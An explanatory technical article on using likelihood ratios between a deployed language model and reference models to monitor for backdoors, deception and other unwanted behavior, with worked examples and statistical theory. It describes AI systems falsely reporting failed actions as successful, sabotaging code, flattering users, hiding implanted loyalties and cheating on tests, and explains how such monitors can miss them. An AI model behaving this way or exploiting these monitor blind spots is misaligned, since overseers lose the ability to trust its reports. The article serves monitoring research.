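# Reference-model likelihood ratios as monitors for unwanted model behavior

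## What a reference-model monitor compares

A reference-model monitor checks the output of an AI language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by comparing the probabilities that that model and a second one assign to the same text. Language models work by assigning probabilities to words, so any of them can assign a probability to text that another wrote. When the chatbot's answer is much more probable under its own model than under a trusted second model, something about the chatbot or the request is unusual. The monitor expresses the gap as a number and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. In a variant, developers deliberately make the second model behave badly, and the monitor measures how closely the chatbot's answers resemble that model's.

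Operators want such a check because a model can behave well in tests and badly in use. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when a company downloads or updates a model that others trained and an attacker has planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Unwanted behavior can also occur without an attacker. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes conversations in which an assistant flatters the user to an extreme, or reports success after a software call has failed.

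Developers also audit models for hidden behavior before release. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked directly. An audit assesses one version of a model at one time. As Wen and colleagues point out, the operator may then receive a new version or change the configuration, and repeating the audit each time is expensive. If the model fails the audit, the operator has few choices beyond discarding it. A monitor assesses each query, so the operator can divert the suspicious ones and keep serving the rest. However, the monitor must run on all traffic, usually without delaying it much, and it can react only once the behavior has begun.

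### The probability of a response

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

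Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the whole continuation: 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, for "all the". The same rule covers a response y of any length to a prompt x. If M is the deployed model, the one whose output the operator wants to watch, then

M(y|x) = M(y₁|x) × M(y₂|x, y₁) × M(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

where y₁ is the first token of the response, y₂ the second, and so on. These products shrink fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and a longer one soon falls below the smallest number a computer can store. In another chapter of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the standard remedy, which is to add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, "all the" scores −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text. It is never above zero, and the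 closer it lies to zero, the likelier the text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how narrow training can erode a model's safety, computes it in just this way, summing over the tokens of the assistant's reply and averaging over a dataset of aligned or misaligned replies.

A second model can score a response without generating one. The monitor gives that model the prompt and the finished response, then records the probability the model assigns to each token in the response. This takes a single pass through the model.

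Differences in tokenization or temperature can spoil the comparison. Models that split text into different tokens have no matching positions to compare, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that even length-adjusted probabilities are hard to compare across very different tokenizers. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token. In their textbook's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. If a monitor used the sharpened probability for one model and the original for the other, it would measure a gap of 0.77 nats on that token even if the models were identical.

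### Where reference models come from

Most reference models exist because developers train language models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue any kind of text but has not been trained as an assistant. Developers then train it on example instructions with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Fine-tuning means any further training of a pretrained model on new data, whether a developer does it to make a polite assistant or a legal specialist, or an attacker does it to plant a backdoor. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally share a tokenizer and most of what they learned, so a difference between their probabilities is probably due to the later training.

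Any second model in such a comparison is a reference model (R), which can play several roles. One is the trusted reference (G), a model that the operator believes does not share the unwanted behavior. Wen and colleagues suggest a small public model whose file the operator has verified and keeps apart from all outside updates. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can prove a model clean, so it allows a reference with a backdoor, provided the attacker who backdoored the deployed model did not plant that one too. Both groups use references weaker than the deployed model. The drawback is that a weak model gives some tokens low probability because they are bad, and others because it lacks the knowledge to predict them.

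A skewed reference (B) is a model trained or prompted toward the unwanted behavior. A background model represents text in general and is used to cancel whatever makes a text likely or unlikely under every model, such as common phrases. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use an ordinary base model as the background model because its training data covers so much of human language.

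### Two scores

The first way of combining these models is the deployed-versus-reference score:

log M(y|x) − log R(y|x)

The score measures how far the deployed model departs from the reference on a given response. A score of zero means the two models give the response the same probability, and higher scores are more suspicious. Li and colleagues apply the same comparison to single tokens. They flag any token at least 20 times as probable under the deployed model as under the reference, which is a log-ratio of about 3 nats.

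Zero is a poor alarm threshold. A model tends to produce text to which it assigns high probability, so the score, averaged over the deployed model's own outputs, is positive whenever the two models differ at all. (This average is the KL divergence between the two models.) An operator therefore has to learn from harmless traffic which scores are normal. A high score also doesn't identify the cause of the difference, since a house style, a specialist vocabulary and a planted backdoor can all raise it.

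The second is the two-reference score:

log B(y|x) − log G(y|x)

The score log B − log G measures whether a response is more likely under the skewed reference B or the trusted reference G. The deployed model M cancels when we subtract its score against B from its score against G: (log M − log G) − (log M − log B) = log B − log G. A monitor can therefore compute this score for text of unknown origin or for a model that releases only text, as many commercial services do. Unlike log M − log G, it counts only departures toward B, so its usefulness depends on whether B's training captured the behavior that matters.

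Zhang and colleagues built a spam detector by fine-tuning one copy of a language model on spam and another on ordinary messages. They then took the ratio of the probabilities the two copies assigned to each incoming message.

The sign of the score varies across this literature. For their main method, Zhang and colleagues divide the base model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's, so a high value marks text foreign to the fine-tuned model's specialty. If the fine-tuned model is the deployed one and the base model is its reference, this is the deployed-versus-reference score with its sign reversed. Their order suits an operator who trusts the fine-tuning and worries about text it made less likely. An operator who distrusts the fine-tuning will worry about text it made more likely, which gets a high value in the deployed-versus-reference order.

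### A short response, scored twice

Suppose a prompt contains a computer log showing that a backup failed, followed by a user's question, "Did the backup finish?" The deployed model replies, "Yes, it did." The probabilities below are invented, and both scores use the trusted reference G.

| Token | M | G | B | log M − log G | log B − log G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.22 |
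| , | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| it | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| did | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole response | 0.216 | 0.00864 | 0.1728 | 3.22 | 3.00 |

Compared with the trusted model, the response is 25 times as likely under the deployed model (3.22 nats) and 20 times as likely under the skewed model (3.00 nats). Nearly all of this difference comes from the first token. After "Yes", grammar determines most of the rest, and an honest model would finish the sentence in much the same way. A monitor that averaged over tokens would report 0.8 nats here, and less if the reply were a paragraph long.

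The two scores agree in this case, but they can differ. Suppose the deployed model has had extra training in Swahili and gives a harmless Swahili reply a probability of 0.2, while both references give it 0.002. The deployed-versus-reference score is then 4.6 nats, and the two-reference score is zero. If the deployed and trusted models each give a nasty reply a probability of 0.01, and the skewed model gives it 0.25, the deployed-versus-reference score is zero and the two-reference score is 3.2 nats.

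### Unfamiliar, harmful, deceptive

Neither score directly measures whether an output is bad, so a monitor's designer has to decide what a high value should indicate. Feng and colleagues separate two questions: "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" A third question, relevant to deception, is whether the output matches what the system has been told.

An output is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it is unlike the data a model or detector was trained on. Feng and colleagues created OOD examples with nothing dangerous or false in them by machine-translating harmless English conversations into Swahili, a language outside their monitors' safety training.

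Harmful text can be entirely familiar, so there is no particular reason to expect a monitor for unusual text to flag it. For example, accurate instructions for making a poison, written in plain English in answer to a plain request, are honest, and safety datasets contain many similar examples.

Deception is harder to separate from harm. An output is deceptive here if it steers the reader toward a belief that contradicts information the system has, so a mistake made in ignorance doesn't count. A bluff in a card game that the user asked to play is deceptive, but it is familiar and harmless. Examples outside such games are open to dispute, because many people would consider any deception of a user harmful in itself.

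In one conversation that Feng and colleagues describe, an assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, the software returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the task was added. Function calls always succeed in the monitors' training data, so the failed call is new to the monitors, and the assistant's reply is also deceptive. The reply is word for word what a truthful assistant would write after a successful call, and only the error message shows that it is false. A reference model can distinguish the two cases only if the monitor includes that message in the prompt x and the model's probabilities change in response to it.

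### Measuring a monitor

The choice of target also decides how good a monitor appears to be. Here are nine invented outputs with their scores.

| Output | Score (nats) | Harmful | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, after a new kind of trick prompt | 5.1 | yes | yes |
| Friendly chat in Swahili | 4.6 | no | yes |
| False report that a backup finished | 3.2 | yes | no |
| Flattery that feeds a delusion | 1.4 | yes | no |
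| Cake recipe | 0.9 | no | no |
| Plain instructions for making a poison | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Train times | 0.2 | no | no |
| Summary of a news story | −0.1 | no | no |
| Polite refusal | −0.5 | no | no |

With a threshold of 3 nats, the monitor flags two of the four harmful outputs, so its recall (the share of harmful outputs it flags) is 50%. It also flags one of the five harmless outputs, the Swahili chat, for a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 1 nat raises recall to 75% without adding false positives. Raising it to 5 nats removes the false positive but reduces recall to 25%.

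AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless output, and the harmful one scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. For detecting unfamiliar outputs, the same nine scores give an AUROC of 1.0, because the two unfamiliar outputs have the highest scores. The choice of reference can also affect results on real data. In the spam experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.866 on a set of text messages when they compared a base model with one tuned on ordinary messages, and 1.000 when they replaced the base model with one tuned on spam. However, spam can usually be recognized by its wording, unlike the false backup report.

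An AUROC depends on which good cases the bad ones are compared with. Wen and colleagues test each prompt with and without the backdoor's trigger, so that a difference in topic cannot be mistaken for a detection. A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still be useless in deployment, where operators can tolerate very few false alarms. At a million conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms. Feng and colleagues therefore set the threshold at the score that 1% of safe conversations exceed, and report recall at that threshold. These safe conversations resemble the training data, and the Swahili chats form a separate test, so the 1% rate may not hold for unusual harmless traffic.

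## What likelihood-ratio theory promises and assumes

A monitor that compares a response's probabilities under two models is applying a likelihood-ratio test, which statisticians have studied since the 1930s. Under strict conditions, no other test on the same data can perform better, but monitors for language models only partly meet those conditions.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, asked how best to choose between two explanations of the same data. For a monitor, the data is a response y to a prompt x. The two explanations are an acceptable process, which produces y with probability G(y|x), and a bad process, which produces it with probability B(y|x).

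Any monitor with a fixed threshold flags a fixed list of responses. The list's total probability is the false positive rate under G and the recall under B. The operator sets a limit on the false positive rate and wants the list with the highest recall. According to the lemma, the best list is built by adding responses in descending order of B/G until the false positive rate reaches the limit.

Suppose an assistant has failed to send an email, and the user asks whether it went out. The probabilities below are invented.

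| Reply | Honest assistant (G) | Deceptive assistant (B) | Ratio B/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's sent." | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 |
| "It should be there by now." | 0.03 | 0.24 | 8 |
| "Let me check." | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| "No, sending failed." | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

With a limit of 5% false positives, the operator can flag the top two replies and catch the deceptive assistant 64% of the time. Flagging "Let me check" instead would also produce 5% false positives but catch it 6% of the time.

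The proof generalizes this swap. Let k be the ratio at which the lemma's list stops, and suppose a rival list has the same false positive rate. After removing the responses that appear on both lists, the remaining responses on each list have the same total probability under G, which we call g. Those on the lemma's list each have a ratio of at least k, so their total probability under B is at least kg. Those on the rival list each have a ratio below k, so their total probability under B is at most kg. The rival list therefore catches no more than the lemma's list does. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the responses, so a threshold on log B − log G gives the same list.

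Other tests can be noticeably worse. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a statistician uses five measurements to check whether a population varies more than it should. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test misses a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time, compared with 49% for a test based on the ordinary sample variance.

The guarantee concerns long-run error rates. Neyman and Pearson called a test a "rule of behaviour" and said it could not establish whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case. The guarantee holds only if B and G are both completely known and the response comes from one of them.

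### Bad output is a family of distributions

Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis simple if it fixes the probability of every outcome, and composite otherwise. Watermark detection comes close to the simple case. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text, so the developer knows how the text differs from unmarked text. *TANGO* (2026) describes a watermark for models that fill in masked tokens, with a detector that counts matches with the watermark's pattern. Under three stated approximations, that count gives exactly the likelihood-ratio test.

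Unwanted behavior has no single distribution specified in advance. It includes flattery, sabotage, leaked passwords and much else, each with its own distribution, and the best test for one can be useless for another. Neyman and Pearson show this with a population whose average might be too high or too low. The best test flags high samples if the average can only be too high and low samples if it can only be too low, so no single test is best for both. Similarly, a skewed reference trained to agree with everything the user says will give a low score to an assistant that has become hostile.

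One remedy is to average. Suppose the operator can list several kinds of bad behavior, B₁, B₂ and so on, and gives each a weight w₁, w₂, … according to how common it is likely to be. The weighted average

B̄(y|x) = w₁B₁(y|x) + w₂B₂(y|x) + …

is a single known distribution, so the lemma applies to B̄/G and gives the highest average recall. The price is modest. B̄ is always at least wᵢBᵢ, so averaging lowers the score for behavior i by at most −log wᵢ. With a thousand equally weighted behaviors, the loss is at most 6.9 nats. In practice, a developer can approximate B̄ by training one skewed reference on a mixture of bad examples. However, a behavior that nobody thought to include has a weight of zero, and this limit on the loss doesn't cover it.

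Another remedy is to design the test for the hardest case in the family. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) compares both approaches for watermarks, where the family is narrow enough to describe mathematically. For misbehavior in general, the hardest case is a bad response that an honest model would have been equally likely to write. Its log-ratio is zero, so a test designed for it cannot detect anything.

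A vague description of the family is a poor substitute for either remedy. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a chat model different hidden instructions and scored its answers with a base model. Amram got a two-reference score from a single base model by scoring each answer twice, with a different description of the assistant placed before the conversation each time. One description said only that the assistant had a hidden intention, was getting no opportunity to act on it and was behaving well. The score comparing this description with a neutral one separated ordinary answers from those of a model told to secretly want to harm the user, with an AUROC of 0.95 over batches of 30 answers. It also separated ordinary answers from those of a model told to love owls, with an AUROC of 1.00, although that model had no secret. When Amram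 compared the two unusual models directly, the owl-loving model got the higher hidden-intention score in almost every batch.

### References that only approximate

Even for a single well-defined behavior, the operator has only trained approximations of B and G. Write b for the error in the first model's log-probability of a response, and g for the error in the second's. The measured score is then

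true log-ratio + b − g

Errors that the two models share cancel in the ratio, which is a reason to build both from the same base model. Errors they don't share can add up as the response gets longer. If training on bad examples happened to make the skewed reference 0.02 nats per token better at predicting ordinary code, a harmless 500-token program would score 10 nats too high.

Amram's experiment measures how much detection performance such approximations lose, because the true ratio is available. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which wrote the answers, can score each one under the secret-harm instruction and under its default instructions. Amram had already removed answers that looked harmful, and the harm instruction itself told the model to behave well, yet the true ratio still distinguished single secret-harm answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.97. With the base model and written descriptions,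 the AUROC fell to 0.62 for single answers, though it reached 0.94 for batches of 30. Having the exact instructions helped little when the probabilities came from the wrong model. Amram gave those instructions to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a chat model from a different family, and it achieved only 0.61 on batches of 30, compared with 1.00 for the true ratio.

### From a ratio to the odds

An operator deciding whether to interrupt a conversation needs to know the probability that the response is bad. Calculating that probability from a likelihood ratio also requires the base rate, which is the share of all responses that are bad.

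For a given prompt, the chance that a response is bad and reads exactly y is P(bad|x) × B(y|x). The chance that it is acceptable and reads exactly y is P(ok|x) × G(y|x). Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

P(bad|x, y) / P(ok|x, y) = P(bad|x) / P(ok|x) × B(y|x) / G(y|x)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the score, which is the log-likelihood ratio. If one response in 10,000 is bad, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, or −9.2 nats in logs. A response then needs a score of about 9.2 nats to be as likely bad as acceptable, and about 13.8 nats to be 99% likely to be bad. The prior odds also depend on the prompt. A backdoored model may be harmless on almost all prompts and nearly certain to misbehave on those containing the trigger, but the score does not include this difference in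 prior odds.

These figures hold only for the true ratio. Amram found that scores from the base model typically overstated the evidence about threefold. Each nat of score represented roughly 0.3 nats of evidence, so a response would need a score of about 31 nats to reach even odds. For some comparisons, the zero point was also wrong. When Amram added up the scores of 30 answers to test for secret harm, a total of zero should have meant even odds, but it meant about an 11% chance of harm, and even odds required a total of about 11 nats.

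Amram could correct most of this by having the tested model produce answers under each hypothesis and fitting the correction to those answers. Fitting the correction to a different pair of hypotheses could leave the scores less informative than a coin toss. An operator could use the first method only if the deployed model would act out the bad behavior on request, and Amram warns that a model with a trained-in objective may not reproduce its hidden behavior when asked.

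The same arithmetic applies to alarms. If a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, an alarm is 90 times as likely on a bad response as on an acceptable one. The alarm therefore provides 4.5 nats of evidence, about half of what is required at a base rate of one in 10,000. The table gives the results for a million responses at four base rates.

| Base rate | Bad responses caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
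|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.8% | 7,200 | 9,920 | 42% |
| 8% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 66.5% | 598,500 | 3,350 | 99.4% |

The 0.8% figure is from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. In the December 2026 version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 test scenarios. The rate in everyday use could be quite different. A run may also contain many outputs, which would make the rate per output lower. Measured base rates can also be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

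*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an AI's unethical actions. It uses 8%, the share of user queries that are malicious, as a stand-in for the unknown rate of model misbehavior. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. At the 8% rate, a monitor that barely meets both standards has a false positive rate of 2.8%. If only one in 10,000 cases were bad, about 0.3% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

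The last row matches one part of the benchmark in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). That part contains 1,881 recordings of an AI agent obeying malicious instructions hidden in its data and 947 of it refusing them. Nearly every alarm on such a collection is right because most of the cases are bad. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that depend on the proportion of bad cases, and report the recall that a monitor achieves while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless cases.

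Improving recall barely helps when bad outputs are rare. If one output in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that caught every bad output but also flagged 1% of good ones would be wrong in 99% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. Software that detects break-ins to computer systems has the same problem. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and that the necessary rate may be too low to achieve.

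### Output that comes from neither reference

The lemma also assumes that the response came from B or from G. In deployment it came from M, a third model. The average two-reference score over M's own outputs shows what the comparison then measures. The two-reference score equals M's score against G minus its score against B, and each of those averages to a KL divergence over responses drawn from M:

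average of (log B − log G) = KL(M‖G) − KL(M‖B)

The identity requires both divergences to be finite. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) describes KL divergence as a measure of how close two distributions are. The average score is therefore positive if M is closer to the skewed reference and negative if M is closer to the trusted one, but it does not measure whether M is bad.

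Suppose that B has learned to flatter users, while M has developed a habit of sabotaging their code. These are invented probabilities for three kinds of response to one prompt:

| Response | G | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound code | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Flattery, no code | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Sabotaged code | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

M is 1.43 nats from G and 1.76 nats from B, so the average two-reference score is −0.33. The monitor would rate this model as closer to the trusted reference, even though it sabotages two thirds of its work. Conversely, a harmless model with a terse style could be closer to B if the bad examples used to train B were all short.

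KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. In the table, KL(M‖G) is 1.43 nats and KL(G‖M) is 0.90 nats. The lecture notes *Information Theory with Applications* (Mendez, 2014) link this asymmetry to the two kinds of error in a likelihood-ratio test, false alarms and misses.

The deployed-versus-reference score does react to the sabotage, since its average is KL(M‖G), or 1.43 nats. However, by the lemma's logic, log M − log R is the best test of whether M or R wrote the response, and the operator already knows that M did. It can double as a test for bad behavior under one further assumption. Suppose M writes exactly like G except in a small fraction ε of cases, when it writes like B. Then

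M/G = (1 − ε) + ε × B/G

M/G rises whenever B/G does, so the two scores rank responses in the same order. The operator therefore gets the best possible test without knowing B. Not needing to know B would also solve the problem of unforeseen behaviors.

The signal can be weak when ε is small. If ε is one in 10,000, a response with even odds of being bad has a B/G of about 10,000, so M/G is only 2, a log-ratio of 0.7 nats. Any harmless difference between the deployed model and its reference, such as a preference for bulleted lists, could easily outweigh this signal. A backdoor is easier to detect this way because ε is close to 1 once the trigger is in the prompt, and the score approaches the full log B − log G.

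The proof that harmless differences cannot push this average below zero is short. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1. Setting t = R/M and averaging over M's outputs gives

average of log(R/M) ≤ (sum of R over M's possible outputs) − 1 ≤ 0

so the average of log M − log R is never negative. Amram ran into this effect after training two copies of a model on answers from the same source in separate runs. Scoring the answers under the copies themselves distinguished their authors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, because each copy gave its own answers a higher probability than any other model did.

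Harmless traffic comes from the monitored model M rather than the reference R, so the operator needs data to set a threshold. If the traffic came from R, the ratio M/R would average at most 1 and could reach 10,000 in at most one response in 10,000, so a threshold of 9.2 nats would guarantee that false positive rate. But if M's harmless responses score 0.05 nats per token on average, a 400-token response will typically score 20 nats. When calibrating the threshold on M's own harmless responses, the operator therefore has to allow for their length. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 requires well over 10,000 of these responses, and any bad responses in the sample may raise the threshold.

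### Learning the ratio from examples

An operator who has examples of good and bad text can also estimate the ratio without modeling either distribution. The method, density-ratio estimation, trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets. If the sets are equally large, an ideal classifier gives a response y the probability

c(y) = B(y) / (B(y) + G(y))

of being bad, so c/(1 − c) equals B/G. An output of 0.95 means a ratio of 19, or 2.9 nats. If the training set contains more of one kind than the other, the operator has to divide out those artificial prior odds.

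*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) explains that the method fails when the two distributions barely overlap, because a classifier can then tell them apart almost perfectly while getting the ratio badly wrong. The usual training loss for a bad example is 0.00005 if the classifier puts the log-ratio at 10 nats and practically zero at 200 nats, so training does little to correct a wrong estimate. In the paper's experiments, estimates often became severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. More data helps little, because the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the divergence, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. Two language models that differ by only 0.1 nats per token reach 20 nats after 200 tokens.

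One way to estimate the ratio between two very different distributions is to build a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turn one into the other. A classifier estimates the ratio between each pair of neighboring datasets, which are similar enough that learning to tell them apart is informative. Multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the original two distributions. In a simple test with one very narrow and one broad bell curve, the chain did better with 100 examples than a single classifier did with 100,000. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes other approaches, including a different loss function and classifiers with more than two classes.

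Rhodes and colleagues tested the chain on bell curves, grids of characters and images of handwritten digits. They consider it promising for language, but good intermediate texts may be hard to make. One of their methods replaces part of one example with the corresponding part of another. Doing this with two responses would often produce nonsense that neither model would write.

Using two language models removes the need for a classifier, since each gives a probability for any text directly. The overlap problem partly remains, because a model's probability for a response unlike anything in its training is an extrapolation, and the difference between two extrapolations may mean little. A developer who builds a skewed reference has to decide how strongly to skew it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examines a related choice. It estimates how often a model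 produces harmful output by sampling from a version steered toward harm, then correcting for the steering with probability ratios. Stronger steering yields more harmful samples but can make the steered version less like the original. Of the versions compared, one optimized for the purpose gave the least variable estimates. A skewed reference for monitoring probably involves a similar tradeoff, because if it is too extreme, it will help detect only blatant misconduct that the deployed model would rarely produce.

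## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a background model

Researchers adopted likelihood ratios for detecting unfamiliar inputs after a simpler idea failed. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested training a single model to estimate how probable every possible input is, then rejecting the inputs it rates as improbable. This method requires no examples of unfamiliar data and no guess about what it looks like. For a long time researchers doubted that anyone could model something as complex as a photograph well enough. By 2018 they had models that seemed good enough, but the method still gave the wrong answer with them.

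### The likelihood paradox

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, a higher likelihood than the kind of picture they had been trained on.

A model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 for house numbers. A dimension here is one color value of one pixel, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was large, at about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, per picture. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also gave a higher likelihood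 to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to new clothing pictures. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than new house numbers. One of the failing models, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens, so there was little reason to think that models of text would avoid the problem.

Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. As a simplified example, suppose the familiar data follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. An input's log-density is below the log-density at the center by half the input's squared distance from the center. This difference averages 1,536 nats for familiar inputs but only 1,229 for unfamiliar inputs with the same mean and a variance of 0.8, so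 the unfamiliar inputs score about 307 nats higher on average.

The pixel values in SVHN, a dataset of house-number pictures, have a similar average to those in CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They found that graying pictures raised their likelihood, and that pictures of a single flat color had the highest likelihood.

A model can give house numbers a high density and still almost never generate one. In the bell-curve example, the density peaks at the center, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it, because the region close to the center has so little volume.

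The models' design may also contribute. Glow generates a picture by transforming a random draw from a bell curve with one peak. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained it only on trousers and sneakers and gave it a starting distribution with two peaks, one for each. The average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, which made the digits far easier to reject. But models with one peak still showed the paradox when trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone, so a mismatch in the number of peaks can't be the whole explanation.

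### Cancelling the background

A program that identifies bacteria from their DNA will encounter many uncatalogued species, and it should not assign them to a known class. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on DNA from 10 known classes and tried to recognize new classes by their low likelihood. The AUROC was 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. With pictures of clothing, the likelihood depended on how much of the picture was black (a correlation of 0.85).

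Their explanation divides an input into a background part, which follows general statistics of this sort, and a semantic part, which contains the patterns specific to the familiar data. If the two parts are independent, then

log p(x) = log p + log p(semantic part)

When the background makes up most of the input, its term dominates the log-likelihood. A second model that predicts the background equally well but hasn't learned the semantic patterns gives nearly the same background term, so subtracting its log-likelihood from the first model's removes most of that term.

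The method has four steps.

1. Train a model on the familiar data.
2. Make a corrupted copy of that data. At each position, with a probability of usually 10% to 20%, replace the letter or pixel value with a different one chosen at random.
3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the corrupted copy. Penalizing large weights during training can help to keep it from learning the finer patterns.
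4. For a new input, subtract the trained model's log-likelihood from the background model's. A high result marks the input as unfamiliar. (Ren and colleagues subtract in the other order, so for them a low result does.)

In an invented example, a picture of a shirt and a picture of a digit have 784 pixels each. Every black pixel has a negative log-likelihood of 0.1 nats under both models. For every other pixel, the value is 3.6 nats under the background model. Under the trained model, it is 3.0 nats in the shirt, whose patterns the model learned in training, and 3.5 nats in the digit.

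| Picture | Black pixels | Other pixels | Trained model | Background model | Background minus trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt (familiar) | 400 | 384 | −1,192 | −1,422 | −230 |
| Digit (unfamiliar) | 640 | 144 | −568 | −582 | −14 |

The trained model alone assigns the digit a log-likelihood 624 nats higher. After the subtraction, the black pixels no longer matter, and the digit gets the higher, more suspicious score. This is partly because the digit has fewer informative pixels, and the subtraction does not adjust for their number.

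In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the correction reversed the failure on pictures and helped moderately with DNA. The last column gives the share of familiar inputs the ratio would flag at a threshold that catches 80% of unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | False positives, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.1% |
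| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 | 6% |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 | 47% |

An AUROC near zero, as in the first two rows, means that the detector ranks almost every pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs the wrong way round. The DNA test is more realistic. The likelihood ratio beat every other method compared there, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.697, but a laboratory could hardly use a detector that flags half of the bacteria from known classes. New classes were also harder to detect when they were more closely related to known ones.

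For these results, Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate in step 2 using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. This weakens the method's original appeal of needing no such data, although they report that simulated examples can also be used.

Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish clothing pictures from corrupted ones, which in theory estimates the same likelihood ratio as the two models. The classifier got an AUROC of 0.455 on the digits, while the two models got 0.994. They suggest that a classifier learns whatever features reveal the corruption, and these may not help it detect digits.

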